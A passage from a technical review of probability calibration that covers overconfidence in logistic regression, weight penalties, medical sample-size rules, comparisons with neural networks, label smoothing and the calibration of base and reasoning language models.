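This curve starts almost flat at z = 0 and then steepens. In theory and in simulations, the resulting classifier was underconfident only for stated probabilities between 0.50 and about 0.51. No curve of this type can make a model underconfident at every confidence level, because a curve that levels off at 1 must bend downwards somewhere. The exception therefore mainly shows that the shape of the curve matters.

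### Penalties on the weights

Few people fit logistic regression with many features and no penalty. The most common penalty is L2, which penalizes the squared length of the weight vector and so keeps it short, as weight decay does. According to Bai and colleagues, this generally improves calibration as long as it doesn't turn the weight vector too far from the true direction.

With a penalty of (λ/2) × L̂² on the average loss, the condition for stretching the logits changes to

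(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) zᵢ = −λL̂²

The right side is negative, so scaling up the logits would reduce the training log loss. In this sense, the model is underconfident on its training data, which offsets some of its overconfidence on new data. If λ is too large, the model becomes underconfident on new data as well.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, calculated this trade-off for large problems. Without a penalty, the model was overconfident even where its accuracy was close to the best possible. With ten cases per feature and moderate label noise, its error rate was 17.4%, compared with 17.3% for the optimal method using the same data.

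With heavy label noise, the training data became separable below about 2.4 cases per feature, and without a penalty the weights then grow without limit. Cases to which the model gave a probability of 0.75 were then actually 50:50. When the weights are very large, only cases almost exactly on the boundary get a confidence that low, and the model has no useful information about their labels.

People usually choose λ by comparing results on held-out data, and the metric they compare affects calibration. In the linear model, choosing λ for the lowest error rate or the lowest log loss gave nearly the same accuracy. The λ chosen for log loss usually gave less overconfidence, and with few cases per feature it gave mild underconfidence. But with more cases and more label noise, the λ chosen for error rate sometimes gave better calibration. Log loss is the safer default because it depends on the predicted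 probabilities, but the resulting model still needs to be checked with a reliability diagram.

### More features than cases

In the theory of Bai and colleagues, every feature is a separate input that might matter, so adding features also makes the true pattern harder to find. Widening a neural network's layers doesn't change the inputs. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) used random features to separate the effect of having more features from the effect of a harder pattern, in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*. They passed the inputs through a first layer with fixed random weights and trained only a logistic regression on its outputs. This model is still linear in its features, but the number of features can grow while the inputs and the training cases stay the same.

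They used two training cases per input and labels so noisy that even a classifier that knew the true probabilities would be wrong 33% of the time. With a vanishingly small penalty, overconfidence rose with the number of features until it peaked at the interpolation threshold, where the model can just fit all its training labels. At the peak, cases to which the model gave a probability of 0.75 were again really 50:50. With still more features, overconfidence fell but did not disappear.

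More features can improve calibration if they are only new combinations of the same inputs. This improvement depends on the small penalty. With no penalty and unlimited training, a stated probability of 0.75 would correspond to an actual probability of 0.5 everywhere past the threshold.

A stronger penalty smoothed out the peak in the error rate but not always the peak in overconfidence. The penalty with the lowest error rate left the model overconfident throughout, with a peak near the threshold. The penalty with the lowest log loss gave better calibration than that, and the model went from overconfident to underconfident as the number of features grew.

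### A straight line and a curved truth

Unlike the errors described so far, errors from a model of the wrong form don't shrink as training data accumulate. Logistic regression assumes that each one-unit increase in a feature changes the log-odds by the same amount. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) point out in *Beyond sigmoids* that logistic regression's reputation for good calibration depends on assumptions like this one.

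Suppose a drug dose of 0, 1 or 2 is the only feature, all three doses are equally common, and the true chance of a response is 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The log-odds rise steeply between doses 0 and 1 and then stay flat, which a straight line can't follow. With unlimited data, logistic regression settles on these probabilities:

| Dose | True chance of response | Fitted probability | Confidence | Accuracy |
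|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The model is overconfident at the highest dose and underconfident at the other two. Its ECE is about 10 points, even though it has only one feature and unlimited training data. The optimality conditions hold, so the average fitted probability equals the true average of 0.63 and the calibration slope is exactly 1, even on new data. The two common checks, comparing the averages and measuring the slope, would therefore miss the problem, but a reliability diagram would show it.

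A linear model with two features can go wrong in the same way when the true boundary between the classes is curved. Where the curve bends away from the model's straight boundary, some cases lie far on the wrong side of the line, and the model misclassifies them with high confidence.

A model with the wrong form isn't always poorly calibrated. On the XOR problem with all four points equally common, the best linear model gives every case a probability of 0.5, so, like the base-rate predictor, it is calibrated but can't tell the classes apart. The wrong form can also cause only a tiny calibration error. In the linear study by Clarté and colleagues, the labels followed a slightly different S-shaped curve from the one that logistic regression assumes. At a predicted probability of 0.75, the calibration error levelled off at about 0.1 points as the number of cases grew.

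Calibration also varies across real datasets. Kull and colleagues applied a statistical test for miscalibration to four kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, on 41 public datasets. On several datasets, all four were significantly miscalibrated.

Adding features can correct a model whose form is wrong. In the dose example, a yes-or-no feature for dose 2 would let the model fit all three probabilities exactly. But every added feature raises d/n. With 200 cases, a slightly wrong straight line may work better than a curve that needs 40 extra terms.

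### Sample-size rules in medicine

Medical statisticians have dealt with this trade-off for decades, because many risk models are logistic regressions fitted to data from a few hundred patients. Their best-known rule is to have at least ten events per variable, where an event is a patient with the outcome of interest. A model with 10 variables for a disease that affects 10% of patients would need 100 events, or 1,000 patients.

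Sur and Candès reject the rule for models with many features, and later work in medicine also found it unreliable for models with few. A newer method by Riley and colleagues calculates the sample size from the number of candidate variables, how common the outcome is and how well the model should predict it. The sample must be large enough for the expected shrinkage factor to be at least 0.90. The shrinkage factor is the number by which the fitted weights must be multiplied to suit new patients, and it is approximately the calibration slope to expect on them. The correction of 0.72 in the worked example is well below 0.90.

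Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the newer method by simulation in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, using 10 variables and a logistic model of the correct form. For each setting, they searched for the smallest sample that gave an average calibration slope of at least 0.90 and a slope under 0.80 in no more than 20% of repetitions. Their measure of how well a model separates patients was AUC, the chance that it gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk than a random patient without it.

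| Share with the outcome | AUC | Patients needed | Riley formula | Events per variable needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.70 | 3,124 | 3,494 | 15.6 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 1,095 | 652 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 1,746 | 1,857 | 17.5 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 693 | 366 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 1,037 | 1,051 | 20.7 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 482 | 255 | 9.6 |

The last column, which follows from the others, shows why no fixed number of events per variable can work. Even with the same 10 variables, the requirement ranges from under 6 to over 20 events per variable. The required number of cases per variable ranges from 48 to 312.

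The Riley formula did well at an AUC of 0.70 but gave sample sizes up to 47% too small at 0.90. When 20% of patients had the outcome and the AUC was 0.90, its sample size of 255 led to an average calibration slope of about 0.80. Liang and colleagues suspect near-separation is the cause. At an AUC of 0.90 and an outcome rate of 5%, about half of the models fitted at the formula's sample size triggered a warning for extreme weights or predictions. The software reported no failure in any of these fits, so an analyst who relied on its error messages would have missed the problem.

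All these figures are for models without a penalty. A penalty can reduce overfitting, but Liang and colleagues note that penalised models need their own evaluation because the result depends on how the analyst chooses the penalty.

### Linear classifiers on network features

Many people now use linear models on top of neural networks. They run their images or texts through a pretrained network, take the values from one of its last layers as features, and fit a logistic regression to their own labels. They can easily mistake the result for a small model that is safe from overconfidence.

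The 50-layer ResNet, a widely used image network, produces 2,048 such features. With 10,000 labelled pictures, the ratio of features to cases is about 0.2, the same as in Sur and Candès's simulations, where a predicted probability of 0.90 corresponded to a true probability of about 0.70. With 4,000 pictures, the ratio is above 0.5, and a linear model can typically separate the classes even if the labels are random. Good features make separation likely at lower ratios too, because the classes are already far apart.

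These comparisons are rough because the theory assumes normally distributed features. In their work on random features, Clarté and colleagues cite a conjecture that similar results hold for features from trained networks, but nobody has proved this in general. The harm also depends on the task and is greatest when labels are noisy or classes overlap, as in many medical images.

The simplest precaution is to choose an L2 penalty by log loss on held-out data. Another is to reduce the number of features before fitting. With 2,000 labelled pictures, compressing 2,048 features to 50 would lower the ratio of features to pictures from about 1 to 0.025, though accuracy would fall if the discarded information was useful. This protection depends on compressing the features without using the labels. If the analyst picks the 50 features that best match the training labels, the model can still fit chance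 patterns, because the analyst has searched through all 2,048. For the same reason, an analyst using the Riley method counts every candidate variable, including those dropped later.

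## What do direct comparisons of linear models and neural networks find?

When researchers fit a linear model and a neural network to the same data, neither is always better calibrated. On hospital records with about 1,600 training cases per feature, logistic regression was slightly better calibrated than a neural network. On image, text and audio features with about ten cases per feature, it was clearly worse calibrated than a pretrained network. The results also depend on how researchers trained and selected each model.

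### Well-calibrated networks in 2005

In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems, including letter recognition, particle physics and two medical tasks. They trained every model on 4,000 cases and tested it on thousands of others. The problems had 16 to 200 inputs, so there were 20 to 250 training cases per input.

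The reliability diagrams of both the networks and logistic regression followed the diagonal closely. Correcting the networks' probabilities afterwards improved them a little on one problem, forest cover classification, but made them worse on average. Before any correction, networks were among the three best methods on squared error and log loss, but logistic regression was not. Since both were well calibrated, the networks' advantage probably came from separating the classes better.

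Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana selected these networks from many of different sizes, so they were not typical. For each problem, they plotted the network with the best calibration before or after correction. To compare losses, they chose the network that did best on 1,000 validation cases. Their results show that a network trained on 4,000 cases can be well calibrated if it is selected for its probabilities, but one selected for accuracy might have been less well calibrated.

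Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that naive Bayes, one of the simplest methods in the comparison, was overconfident, pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1. Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent within each class. With yes-or-no features, it is a linear model, because its logit is a weighted sum of the features.

Suppose two classes are equally common and one feature multiplies the odds of class 1 by 4, giving a probability of 0.80. A second feature that exactly copies the first adds no information, but naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 4 again, giving 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Logistic regression avoids this double counting because it fits all the weights together by minimising log loss. A linear model can therefore be overconfident even with unlimited data.

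### Blood clots in hospital patients

Ko, French and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent result in favour of logistic regression in *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism*. They used records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center to predict which patients would develop a blood clot in hospital. They trained on 132,330 stays from 2018 to 2020 and tested on 62,546 stays from 2021 and the first half of 2022.

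Every model could use all 82 predictors. Only 1,187 training stays involved a clot, about 14 per predictor, but the sample was five times the minimum of 26,523 stays that the researchers had calculated for logistic regression.

| Measure on the later stays | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| Calibration slope | 0.983 | 0.880 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.201 | 0.162 |
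| Average calibration gap | 0.37 points | 0.54 points |
| Brier score (mean squared error) | 0.0122 | 0.0123 |

The two models separated patients almost equally well, but the network's predictions were too extreme. With 864 clots among the later stays, the standard error of a calibration slope is very roughly 0.03, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Putting the network's slope and intercept into the calibration formula shows that it overestimated risk only when it predicted a risk above about 79%. Most of its predictions were below 10%, so almost all of them were too low. Where it predicted a 0.5% risk, the formula gives an actual risk of 1.1%, compared with 0.7% for logistic regression. Ko and colleagues interpreted the slope differently, as a sign that the network overestimated risk for high-risk patients and underestimated it for low-risk ones.

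Both models underestimated risk partly because clots became more common, rising from 0.90% of stays in the training period to 1.38% in the later one. The calibration errors in the table therefore reflect both overfitting and a change in the patients or their care.

The Brier scores differ by only 0.0001, but we can infer little about calibration from this when the outcome is so rare. Predicting the later average risk of 1.38% for every patient would score 0.0136, so all useful models must score in the narrow range below that. The Brier score also squares errors, which makes small ones hard to detect. Predictions that are half a percentage point too low for every patient add only 0.000025, although half a point is more than a third of the average risk.

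The difference is easier to see at a predicted risk of 2%, the level at which Ko and colleagues judged that doctors should consider treatment. Logistic regression flagged 6,508 stays, which included 69% of the clots. The network flagged 5,465 stays, which included 64%. Logistic regression caught about 43 more clots by flagging 1,043 more stays. That is about one clot per 24 extra stays, or 4%, which is above the 2% threshold.

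The network's AUC fell from 0.909 on the training data to 0.890 on the later stays, while logistic regression's barely changed, from 0.896 to 0.894. This fits the idea that the network had learned more chance patterns. But the random forest's AUC fell much further, from 0.993 to 0.886, and its calibration slope was 0.951, closer to 1 than the network's. A random forest averages many decision trees that can each nearly memorise their training data. Averaging moves predictions for new patients away from 0 and 1, so a large generalization gap doesn't always cause severe overconfidence.

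This result comes from one network at one hospital, and results from smaller medical studies are mixed. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study that tried to distinguish type 1 from type 2 diabetes in 1,464 young adults. On patients from other centres, the neural network had a calibration slope of 0.995 and logistic regression had a slope of about 0.90.

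### Thirty tabular datasets

Results from many datasets depend less on the quirks of any one. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested 21 classifiers on 30 two-class problems with tabular data, such as financial or medical records. They split each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. They ranked the classifiers by log loss, from 1 for the best to 21 for the worst, and averaged the ranks.

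TabICL, a pretrained neural network that takes the labelled training cases as part of its input and classifies new cases without changing its weights, came first with an average rank of 2.5. An ordinary multilayer network was among the bottom three, together with naive Bayes and a nearest-neighbour method. These three tended to do worse than always predicting the base rate. Logistic regression ranked below the leading group of four but above the bottom three, including the ordinary network.

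The ordinary network's poor result is weak evidence about flexible models in general. Manokhin and Grønhaug tuned none of the models and gave them all the same minimally prepared data, with categories turned into whole numbers and missing measurements replaced with 0. Ordinary networks usually need inputs on similar scales, and a linear model has trouble with category codes whose order means nothing. A ranking by log loss also doesn't show whether the network did poorly because of its calibration or its ability to separate the classes.

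The effect of correcting the probabilities is more informative, because correction hardly changed accuracy. Manokhin and Grønhaug set aside some of the training data and used it to fit five correction methods to each model. Averaged over all models and datasets, the changes in log loss were:

| Correction method | Average change in log loss | Share of cases improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers predictors | −14.2% | 63.2% |
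| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% |
| Isotonic regression | Slight increase | |
| Pearsonify | Marked increase | |

The effect of correction varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Correction generally helped linear discriminant analysis, a linear model that assumes normally distributed features. It seldom helped TabICL, a pretrained neural network for tables, but beta calibration improved TabPFN, another such network. Correction generally worsened CatBoost, which uses boosted decision trees. In this comparison, a linear model needed correction more than the best neural network did.

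Linear discriminant analysis probably needed the correction for much the same reason as naive Bayes. It derives its probabilities from an assumption about the features that real tabular data often violates, instead of fitting them by log loss. Part of the harm to CatBoost may have come from setting aside data for the correction, which left less for training. Manokhin and Grønhaug point out this problem and note that they ran no significance tests.

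### Logistic regression on a frozen network

The strongest evidence against logistic regression comes from a setting with few cases per feature. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) passed images, texts and sounds through pretrained networks with fixed weights. They compressed the outputs to a chosen number of features without using the labels, then trained nine classifiers on these features. This gave 22,820 comparisons on identical data, across 14 datasets and many sample sizes.

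| Classifier | Average rank: accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 3.27 | 2.12 | 2.93 |
| Logistic regression | 3.20 | 3.33 | 3.96 |
| Two-layer neural network | 4.60 | 4.79 | 5.31 |

Logistic regression was narrowly the most accurate of the nine models, but TabPFN gave better probabilities, as measured by log loss and ECE. The ordinary two-layer network did worse than logistic regression on all three measures. On log loss and ECE, the two networks differed more from each other than either did from logistic regression.

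Zhang and colleagues looked most closely at a setting with ten classes, 100 training examples per class and 96 features. Logistic regression had an ECE of 6.9 points, and TabPFN had 3.1. The ratio of features to training examples was about 0.1, high enough for the theory of Bai and colleagues to predict noticeable overconfidence in a model without a penalty. The ten-class logistic regression also had 970 weights and constants to learn, nearly one per training example.

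The log losses suggest logistic regression was overconfident. It had a log loss of 0.581 and an accuracy of 88.9%. A linear support vector machine, which draws a boundary with a wide margin, had almost the same accuracy (88.5%) and a higher ECE (8.8 points), but a log loss of only 0.399. Confident mistakes are the most likely explanation for logistic regression's higher loss.

Dividing all the logits by one number, chosen by cross-validation, reduced the ECE of the other classifiers to about the level of uncorrected TabPFN. Much of their calibration error therefore came from the overall scale of their logits. TabPFN still had a lower log loss and higher accuracy than any of the corrected classifiers.

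### Word counts against a fine-tuned encoder

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compares logistic regression with Laya, a neural language model of about 395 million parameters. Laya reads a message and a question, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives a probability for each answer. The logistic regression used weighted counts of words and short character sequences (n-grams). Another language model wrote all the messages and labels, and Khan and Misri tested both models on 1,065 new messages from the same source.

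With 143 training messages, the logistic regression had an ECE of 12.3 points and the network 6.7. With all 2,818, the regression had an ECE of 15.9 points and the network 7.0, although the two models were by then almost equally accurate, at 85.9% and 86.9%.

The linear model was worse calibrated here, but probably more from underconfidence than overconfidence. With all the training messages, the logistic regression had an ECE of 15.9 points and an error rate of 14.1%. A model that is overconfident in every bin can't have an ECE above its error rate, because its confidence can't exceed 100%, so the logistic regression must have been underconfident in some bins. Overconfidence probably contributed much less than 14.1 points, since it could contribute that much only if every mistake fell in a bin with a confidence of 100%.

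A weight penalty is a plausible cause. Khan and Misri used the same penalty setting for every sample size instead of choosing it by log loss. With 143 messages, the error rate was much higher than the ECE, so the same argument can't establish the direction.

The network was overconfident at both sizes, by 4.8 points with 143 messages and 6.6 with 2,818, even though its training procedure corrected its logits using held-back training messages. With all the data, the network was better calibrated by ECE, but someone mainly worried about overconfidence might still have preferred the logistic regression.

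### What separates the cases

The table collects the main results. Its measures differ, so the figures are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Comparison | Training cases | Features | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, eight problems | 4,000 each | 16–200 | Close to the diagonal | Close to the diagonal |
| Ko and colleagues | 132,330 | 82 | Slope 0.983 | Slope 0.880 |
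| Manokhin and Grønhaug, 30 problems | Varied | Varied | Log loss above the bottom three | Ordinary network in the bottom three; TabICL first |
| Zhang and colleagues, ten classes | 1,000 | 96 | ECE 6.9 points | TabPFN: ECE 3.1 points |
| Khan and Misri, smallest set | 143 | N-grams | ECE 12.3 points | ECE 6.7 points |
| Khan and Misri, full set | 2,818 | N-grams | ECE 15.9 points | ECE 7.0 points |

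The number of cases per feature explains only part of the pattern. Logistic regression did best with 1,600 cases per feature and had much larger errors with ten, but it was also well calibrated in 2005 on a problem with 20 cases per input. The 2005 comparisons used two classes instead of ten classes, and their reliability diagrams were selected for good calibration.

The penalty matters in both directions. Too weak a penalty leaves a linear model overconfident when cases are scarce, and too strong a one makes it underconfident. Alabi and colleagues list an extreme example, a penalised logistic regression for emergency visits in Colombia with a calibration slope of 12.2 on outside patients. Its log-odds would have needed to be about twelve times as large. The review does not establish the cause, which could be the penalty or a difference between the patient groups. (Elsewhere it misreads slopes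 above 1 as overestimation.)

Training length has a similar effect on networks. Khan and Misri trained Laya on the same 143 messages for 54 passes instead of 4. Its accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which could be chance, but its ECE rose from 6.7 to 20.6 points. With 564 messages and 20 passes, the ECE rose from 5.3 to 13.1. We would expect this if repeating a small training set raises confidence faster than accuracy.

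Stopping training too early can cause underconfidence instead. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of an audio network to recognise spoken digits, and stopped training according to accuracy on validation data. With 50 examples per digit, the network was 98.7% accurate but had an ECE of 79 points. Because it made so few errors, almost all of that gap must have been underconfidence, with an average confidence of only about 20%. The network had learned to choose the right digit, but training stopped long before its logits were large enough for its confidence to match its accuracy. Stopping by log loss would have penalised this low confidence.

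Label noise can also make a model underconfident or overconfident, depending on whether the test labels are noisy too. Khan and Misri replaced 20% of Laya's training labels with random wrong answers but kept the test labels clean. Laya's accuracy fell to 83.5% and its average confidence to about 71%, so it became underconfident by 12 points. If the test labels had contained the same noise, its measured accuracy would have been roughly 68%, and the same confidence would have been slightly too high. Laya seems to have learned approximately how unreliable its training labels were instead of memorising them, although correcting its logits also involved noisy labels and may have contributed.

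In these comparisons, pretraining most clearly separates well-calibrated networks from poorly calibrated ones. In *TabReliBench*, a benchmark with 160 classification datasets, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that ten of eleven pretrained table models ranked ahead of a conventional neural network on ECE. They included no linear model, so their results don't show how either kind of network compares with logistic regression.

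TabPFN's pretraining addresses the problem of finite data. Its developers trained it on many artificial datasets, each time showing it some labelled cases and minimising its log loss on others from the same dataset. A network that becomes certain after three matching labels would often be wrong on the other cases, so this training rewards more cautious probabilities, such as 0.8 instead of 1. This caution is only appropriate if the real data resemble the artificial datasets. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, TabPFN had the lowest average ECE with at least 20 examples per class and with up to 96 features, but giving it all of an encoder's features made its calibration worse.

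## Are today's large pretrained models still overconfident?

Many large pretrained models are still overconfident, but no longer all of them. Several recent image classifiers are underconfident on ordinary photographs. Language models trained only to predict text are often well calibrated, but the chat models developers build from them are usually overconfident.

If overconfidence comes from fitting a limited training set too closely, it should fade when a model sees so much varied data that its loss on new data stays close to its training loss. This is mostly what happens in language models before their final stages of training. Fitting the training set too closely doesn't explain why image classifiers are underconfident or chat models are overconfident. More likely, both result from developers training the model on something other than plain log loss.

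### Image models in 2021

Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models from 16 families. Two of the newest designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, unlike the networks of 2017. Their calibration also worsened more slowly than other families' as the researchers blurred or otherwise damaged the images.

The study also tested whether more pretraining data improves calibration. It compared versions of BiT, a family of large ResNets, that had been pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. More pretraining data raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. For one 50-layer model, the ECE after temperature scaling (dividing all logits by one number to correct the overall level of confidence) was 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points, in order of increasing pretraining data.

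This result is weaker evidence against the finite-data explanation than it seems, because all three versions finished their training on the same 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, so the amount of data for the final task never changed. Temperature scaling also removes average overconfidence, which is what extra data should reduce. Still, the result shows that a bigger pretraining set doesn't automatically improve calibration. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture matters, because the best-calibrated families don't use convolutions.

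### Underconfident image classifiers

*Beyond Overconfidence* tested three recent image models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and three older ones on ImageNet, and the recent models' reliability diagrams showed underconfidence. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from Transformers, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4 points. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated, with an ECE of 3.8 points.

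Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6 points and the Vision Transformer's to 2.1. Most of ConvNeXt's error therefore came from logits that were too small overall, and after scaling, ConvNeXt was slightly better calibrated than the Vision Transformer.

The amount of data can't explain the difference between these two models, because both were pretrained on essentially the same large version of ImageNet, with about 22,000 categories, and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000. The researchers list architecture, pretraining and training methods as possible causes, but they didn't retrain any models to separate the effects of each.

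### How softened labels lower confidence

One training method that can produce underconfidence is label smoothing, which replaces a definite label with a slightly uncertain one. Valdenegro-Toro gives an example with three classes, in which the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the model gives the classes the probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, the loss on this example is

−0.8 ln q₁ − 0.1 ln q₂ − 0.1 ln q₃

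With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when the model outputs exactly 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which means the true class's logit exceeds the others by ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. Any larger gap raises the loss, whereas with ordinary labels the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A model that learned this task perfectly from smoothed labels would be right every time with a confidence of 80%.

In general, label smoothing takes a share ε of the label and spreads it evenly over all K classes. If a class has a true probability of p, the expected loss is lowest at

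(1 − ε) × p + ε/K

The loss is therefore no longer proper, and more data can't fix that. In the example, with ε = 0.3 and three classes, a model trained on unlimited data would output 0.73 where the true probability is 0.90.

A common setting is ε = 0.1. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this would lower an otherwise calibrated average confidence from 86.2% to 77.6%, close to the 77% inferred for ConvNeXt. The match is suggestive but could be a coincidence, since other parts of training also affect confidence.

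Mixup, one such method, blends two training pictures and their labels, so a picture that is 70% shirt and 30% coat gets the label 0.7 shirt and 0.3 coat. Valdenegro-Toro notes that mixup improves calibration in experiments. In *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025), however, confidence fell rapidly as the mixing became stronger, and the models became underconfident.

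Label smoothing reduces overconfidence but doesn't ensure that confidence matches accuracy. A network trained with smoothed labels on a small dataset might assign 90% confidence to its predictions and be right 70% of the time, while the same smoothing on a large dataset might leave it underconfident.

### Damaged photographs and medical scans

*Beyond Overconfidence* also tested the six models on copies of the ImageNet pictures damaged in 19 ways, such as fog, blur and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. As the damage got worse, all the models made more mistakes. The ECE of the older models rose, as earlier studies had found, but the ECE of the recent models fell.

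The gap between accuracy and confidence in recent models can shrink on damaged pictures because accuracy falls more than confidence, even if the models' confidence is no better at predicting their errors. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 86% on clean pictures to 70% on damaged ones, while its average confidence falls from 77% to 68%. The gap then shrinks from 9 points to 2.

Results were similar on new photographs. On ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 pictures that other researchers collected using the original ImageNet procedure, the recent models' ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower than on the original test pictures, while the older models' ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even on ImageNet-A, whose pictures were chosen because a ResNet misclassified them.

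Correcting the underconfidence on clean pictures removes this safety margin. In the example, raising the model's confidence to 86% on clean pictures might leave it at 78% on damaged ones, 8 points too high. Fitting a temperature to clean pictures had a similar effect on EVA, raising its ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of damage and by 3.4 points at the highest.

The results differed again on medical images. The researchers fine-tuned four of the models on 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. On all four tasks, the two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNet, were better calibrated than the two Transformers. Minderer and colleagues' suspicion about convolutions would suggest the opposite.

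When the researchers damaged the skin photographs, calibration error rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. An underconfident model's calibration would at first have improved, so these two had probably lost the underconfidence they showed on ImageNet. The researchers conclude that this underconfidence came from training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures, rather than the models' design. This fits the finite-data explanation, although fine-tuning may also have softened the labels by a different amount.

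### How a language model's answer gets a confidence

A language model is also a classifier. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its confidence is simplest to measure on multiple-choice questions. The researcher ends the prompt with "Answer:", reads the logits for the tokens A, B, C and D, and applies a softmax to them. The highest of the four probabilities is the model's confidence.

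Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers because they usually contain several tokens. Some researchers multiply the token probabilities and others average them. Suppose an answer has ten tokens. Nine have a probability of 0.99, and the tenth, a name that decides whether the answer is right, has a probability of 0.5. The product is 0.46, but the average is 0.94. Averaging can therefore make a model look overconfident merely because most of the words in a sentence are easy to predict.

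Different wordings of the same answer also make a model's confidence harder to measure. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.2 and "The capital is Paris" 0.2 answers Paris 80% of the time, but its most likely wording has a probability of only 0.4. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, researchers at Apple estimated the combined probability of all wordings with the same meaning. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning using simple text matching or another language model, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence.

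These numbers and the results below all come from the model's token probabilities. A chat model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I'm 90% sure", but it generates that sentence like any other text, and the stated figure can differ from the token probabilities.

### Why base models can be calibrated

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained to predict the next token in a vast collection of text by minimising log loss. This training explains how its next-token probabilities could be calibrated, but it is less obvious why the model should be calibrated over the meanings of whole answers, since it isn't trained on meanings.

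The Apple researchers extend the result of Błasiok and colleagues, which linked calibration to simple adjustments of a model's outputs. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's answers share one meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower the probability of every wording with that meaning, so that together they have a probability of 0.6, and scale up all the other answers to fill the remaining 0.4. The expected log loss on such a question would change by

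0.6 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.023

The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Pretraining minimizes the loss, so it should already make any such adjustment that the model can easily learn.

Learning it is difficult because the model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely, it has to adjust the probabilities of "It's" and "The" before it reaches the word "Paris", which requires an internal estimate of how likely it is to end up there. The researchers prove that if such estimates are available at each step, the adjustment needs only a small addition to the model, but they don't prove that real training finds this adjustment. They predict that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed.

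They tested this in more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated. A weak model that gets most hard questions wrong can still be calibrated on them if its answers vary from one attempt to the next, because its confidence is then as low as its accuracy.

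Pretraining uses a proper loss and too much text for a model to simply memorise, and the resulting models are usually not overconfident. This is the best evidence from large pretrained models for the finite-data explanation.

### Base models that reason first

Base models were no longer well calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems. The theory predicts this, because a model usually can't determine what its answer will be before working through the problem.

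These models were underconfident. On the school-level problems of GSM8K, the most common of a model's 50 answers was almost always right, but often only a slim majority of the attempts, or fewer, gave that answer. If 30 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong answers, the confidence is only 60%, even though the most common answer is correct.

The researchers tested the explanation by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. They did this for five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and three answer styles. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted the distribution well.

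Base models showed the same contrast on a set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems. They were calibrated when they answered immediately and underconfident when they reasoned first.

Some reports of badly overconfident "base" models on competition mathematics use "base" for models that have had further training after pretraining. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 46.1 points and an accuracy of 27.5% for its base model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The paper calls this model the base because it was the starting point for the experiment, but it was the standard version of Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning turned off. That version had already been trained further after pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about pretraining itself.

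### What instruction tuning changes

Developers turn a base model into a chat model through post-training. They usually start with instruction tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers by minimising log loss. They then train it to give the kinds of answers that people or other models rate highly, and often reward it for solving problems whose answers a computer can check.

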